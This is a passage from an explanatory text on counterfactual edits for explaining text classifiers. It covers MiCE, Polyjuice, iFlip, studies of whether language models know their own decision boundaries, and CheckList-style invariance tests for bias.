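An edit can also reveal that a model relies on a phrase absent from the text, which word scores cannot do. Ross and colleagues trained a question-answering model on data in which the phrase "It is interesting to note that" often preceded the sentence with the right answer. The model was 84 per cent accurate, as was one trained without the planted phrase. But 17.2 per cent of the MiCE edits for the model trained with the phrase inserted it, and one of these changed the answer from "All" to "Three" although the passage still stated that all the children had gone to the university. The same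 percentage for the other model would make this result easier to interpret, since an editor may also insert a phrase because the phrase was common in its training data.

### Edits written by language models

MiCE needs access to the classifier's gradients and takes about 15 seconds per film review. Polyjuice (Wu et al., 2021) generates edited sentences without using any classifier. It is a GPT-2 model trained on existing collections of original and edited sentences. A user can ask for one of eight kinds of edit, including negating a sentence, changing a quantity and deleting a phrase (*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, 2023). Madsen and colleagues point out that the generated sentences become an explanation only when someone runs the classifier on them and keeps those that change its prediction most.

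Newer systems use a large language model to write the edit. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, which runs the classifier on each edit the language model writes. If the label changes to the target, the program stops. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of high-scoring words or the language model's own written criticism of its attempt.

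The next table compares iFlip, using written criticism, with FIZLE, a method that asks once for a minimal edit. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the edits, and BERT was the classifier being explained. In the last two rows, the texts are sentence pairs from SNLI, and the edit changes only the first or only the second sentence. The right-hand columns show RoBERTa's results on the same edits.

| Texts | FIZLE, on BERT | iFlip, on BERT | FIZLE, on RoBERTa | iFlip, on RoBERTa |
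|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| News articles | 41.6% | 90.0% | 34.5% | 78.2% |
| Pairs, first sentence | 40.2% | 56.6% | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| Pairs, second sentence | 53.4% | 68.0% | 82.1% | 72.6% |

On BERT, iFlip had the higher flip rate in every comparison, but its edited news articles were less similar to the originals (0.53 against 0.71).

Much of the gain seems to come from checking each attempt and stopping once one succeeds. With OLMo2-7B, a smaller language model, iFlip reached 74.2 per cent on news articles without feedback and 73.5 per cent with written criticism. When the program kept revising after a success, the figure with criticism fell to 54.8 per cent because later versions undid edits that had worked.

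Importance scores helped little as feedback. On news articles, OLMo2-7B had a flip rate of 79.4 per cent when told to change randomly chosen words, 80.2 per cent with words chosen by SHAP, and 73.0 per cent with words chosen by LIME. When the edits changed the first sentence of a pair, random words did better than any of the four scoring methods. Wang, Wang and Feldhus still consider pointing to high-scoring words an essential part of iFlip, because using the lowest-scoring words instead gave a flip rate about 1 per cent lower and needed somewhat more editing. They suggest the effect is so small because language models often rephrase whole sentences rather than changing only the listed words.

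### Which model should count the flips

The right-hand half of the table shows how often the same edits flip RoBERTa's label. On this measure, FIZLE beats iFlip on three of the four kinds of text, which would lead to a different conclusion about the two methods. But these results don't matter for an explanation of BERT, because a user of BERT wants to know what changes BERT's label.

A different judge makes sense when the question is whether an edit changed the text's true label, which developers need to know when they add edited texts to a training set. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied this use by comparing 15 judge models with 90 people. In one set of news articles edited by a language model, people found that 80 per cent had changed topic, while the judge models' figures ranged from about 31 to 62 per cent. For film-review sentences edited by the same language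 model, the people's figure was 62 per cent and the judge models' ranged from 84 to 88. (These figures assume the published differences are the human figure minus the judge's, since the opposite reading would put some rates above 100 per cent.) Even the best choice of judge was off by an average of 22.8 points. The judges that were most accurate on ordinary texts, because they had been trained on the same dataset, often agreed poorly with people on edited ones.

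Both the prediction and the true label are worth recording after each edit. If an edit turns praise into complaint and the prediction changes to match, the classifier has responded correctly, and the user learns little about it that they couldn't have guessed. An edit reveals something particular to the classifier when the prediction changes even though people still read the review as praise, as with "4/10".

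### When a model edits for its own decision

A large language model can both classify a text and write an edit meant to change the label. The edit is then a prediction, because the model hasn't yet classified the edited text. To check it, the tester submits the edited text in a fresh session, where the earlier label can't influence the answer.

Kalyvas and colleagues did this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on film reviews and sentence pairs. With a plain request for a minimal edit of a film review, the flip rate rose from 3 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 82 per cent for the largest, and from 17 to 94 per cent for Qwen. Across all settings, each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 points. The lowest figures may partly reflect poor classification, because a model that gives nearly every text the same label can't produce many flips.

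They also asked each model to first name the words behind its decision and then change only those words. The edits usually became smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as evidence. Compared with the plain request, the flip rate rose in 11 of 20 cases and fell in 9, including both tasks for all three of the largest Qwen models. So an explanation can look more sensible to a person but predict the model's behaviour less well.

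A model can have a high flip rate without being able to identify where its decision would change. In an example from the instructions that Kalyvas and colleagues used, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any sentiment classifier would change its label after that edit. To test whether a model can identify the change more precisely, a tester needs to know the smallest edit that would change the label, but for free text there are far too many possible edits to try them all.

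Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore used small tables of data written out as sentences. A house, for instance, had a floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model judged whether its price exceeded $1.5 million. Each dataset contained every combination of the permitted values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers had each of seven language models classify all of them, so they knew the nearest case with the other label for every starting point. They measured overshoot as

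excess distance = *d*(original, model's edit) − *d*(original, nearest case with the other label),

where a distance of 1 spans the whole dataset.

When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the edits were usually valid but far too large. All the edits by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, changed its label, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 for a dataset about income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house expensive, o3 gave a true but nearly useless answer in 46 per cent of cases by describing the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

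When asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the models mostly changed too little. Average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent on the income data, and Llama 3.3 70B's validity fell from 100 to 15 per cent on the house data. On average, the models found a smallest valid edit in 14.9 per cent of cases, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any dataset.

Both errors can mislead a patient. Suppose a model changes its label from high to low risk when blood pressure falls below 128, and the patient's is 135. Telling the patient that they would be low risk at 110 is correct but suggests a much harder goal than necessary. Telling them that 133 would be enough sounds encouraging, but the model would still label them high risk.

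Random variation in the model's answers doesn't explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 per cent of the edits that originally failed also failed under every rewording. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Among these models, though, neither general ability nor extra reasoning clearly helped.

The much higher flip rates on film reviews are consistent with these results. A number can change by a tiny amount, whereas replacing the single word "dull" with "engaging" changes a review's sentiment a lot. Valid edits are therefore easier to write in free text, but it is harder to see how far they overshoot. In either case, a user should run the model on its proposed edit before trusting it, which takes one more prediction.

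### From a highlighted word to a test

A valid edit from MiCE or iFlip involves two texts, the original and the edited version, and the program has already run the classifier on both. Like a deletion score, the edit can't be used to predict the classifier's decision on a third text until someone turns it into a general statement.

In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ask a language model which words decided its label, mask those words, have the model fill the gaps so that the sentiment reverses, and classify the result. With GPT-4o and short product reviews, changing the one word it had named reversed the label in 69 per cent of cases, and changing three did so in 93 per cent. For film reviews of about 213 words, changing three words reversed the label in only 44 per cent. These figures would support the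 model's choice of words only if changing random words reversed the label less often. The product reviews averaged 11 words, and rewriting any three of them can often reverse the sentiment.

A more general method comes from software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a procedure and a program for writing many small tests of a language system's behaviour. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains, it has three types of test:

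- A minimum functionality test checks a simple ability on a collection of easy examples.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and expects the same prediction.
- A directional expectation test changes something that should matter and expects the label to change in a stated way.

The procedure revealed faults that did not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier found new bugs with it, even though they had already tested the classifier extensively. In a separate study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

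An invariance test can check what a highlight suggests. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags the comment "My Muslim neighbour is painting her fence" and "Muslim" has the highest score. A moderator can't tell from the score whether the classifier treats the word as a sign of abuse in general or reacted to something peculiar to this sentence. The moderator can derive a prediction from the first possibility and write it down before running the test. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

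The hypothesis is that replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" in a harmless comment that mentions a person's religion changes it from unflagged to flagged at least 5 per cent of the time. The moderator collects 300 harmless comments and makes two versions of each that differ only in that word. Other people confirm that both versions are harmless and make sense. The classifier then labels all 600 texts, and the moderator counts the pairs in which it flags only the version with "Muslim".

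The moderator also decides in advance that a count of 8 or fewer will refute the hypothesis. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the expected count would be 15 such pairs, and 8 or fewer would occur in only about 3 per cent of tests. If the result is 41, the hypothesis is not refuted, and the estimated rate is about 14 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 18. Without a limit fixed beforehand, a moderator who was convinced by the highlight could treat 6 pairs as confirmation.

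This calculation assumes that the comments are independent draws from the kind of text in question. If three hundred comments share one sentence pattern and differ only in the hobby, the classifier may respond to them all in the same way, and they may provide little more evidence than a handful. Comments from real users are better, but a plain word swap can make a comment inconsistent, for example when it also mentions a mosque. A text generator can help. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes how to direct Polyjuice by replacing the words that refer to a sensitive attribute with blanks. For each text, the researchers generated 16 candidates, filtered and ranked them, and had people rate the best one. However, when the rewriting is more natural, the two versions may differ in more than the attribute.

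The test also needs a control, because some comments lie so close to the threshold that almost any change moves them across it. The moderator can make a second set of pairs from the same comments by swapping words that should be equally harmless, such as "tall" and "short". If these swaps produce nearly as many new flags, the problem is the classifier's instability rather than the word "Muslim".

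### What a changed label leaves open

Many different edits can change the same decision. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with edits that people had written for 76 film reviews, all of which changed the classifier's label. MiCE changed 18 per cent of the words and people changed 15 per cent, but MiCE changed only 30 per cent of the words that people had changed. A classifier's owner who shows a single edit can therefore pick a convenient one. In the review that lost its positive label because of "Iran", changing "disappointed" might also have restored the label, and a reviewer who saw only that edit would have no reason to complain. Showing several edits that have no changed words in common makes it harder to hide the effect of a word like "Iran".

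When an edit changes several words, some of the changes may be unnecessary, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE doesn't guarantee that all of them are needed. A user can check a small edit by undoing parts of it. An edit with five separate changes has 30 smaller versions, counting every combination except none and all, and the classifier can label them in moments. But at MiCE's average rate, a 230-word review has about 40 changed words, which is too many to try every combination. The user can instead undo one change at a time, keeping each reversal that leaves the new label in place. This takes about 40 runs and removes much of the excess, but it doesn't prove that the result is the smallest edit.

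Even a one-word swap between "Muslim" and "Christian" changes more than the religion named, because the words also differ in how often they occur in the training data, which words usually surround them there, and perhaps how many tokens they contain. Repeating the test with "Hindu", "Jewish" and "Buddhist" would show whether the classifier reacts to one religion, to all religions except the most common one, or to rare words in general. The results still wouldn't show how the network produces the reaction. For example, the toy formulas with 6*ab* and 6*a*²*b* give the same label to every review, so no edit using real words can distinguish them.

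A change of label also doesn't show the size of the effect. A fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label and a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't, although the second edit affected the classifier's output far more. Recording the probability for both versions of each pair takes no extra computation and can reveal a consistent shift against one group even when few labels change.
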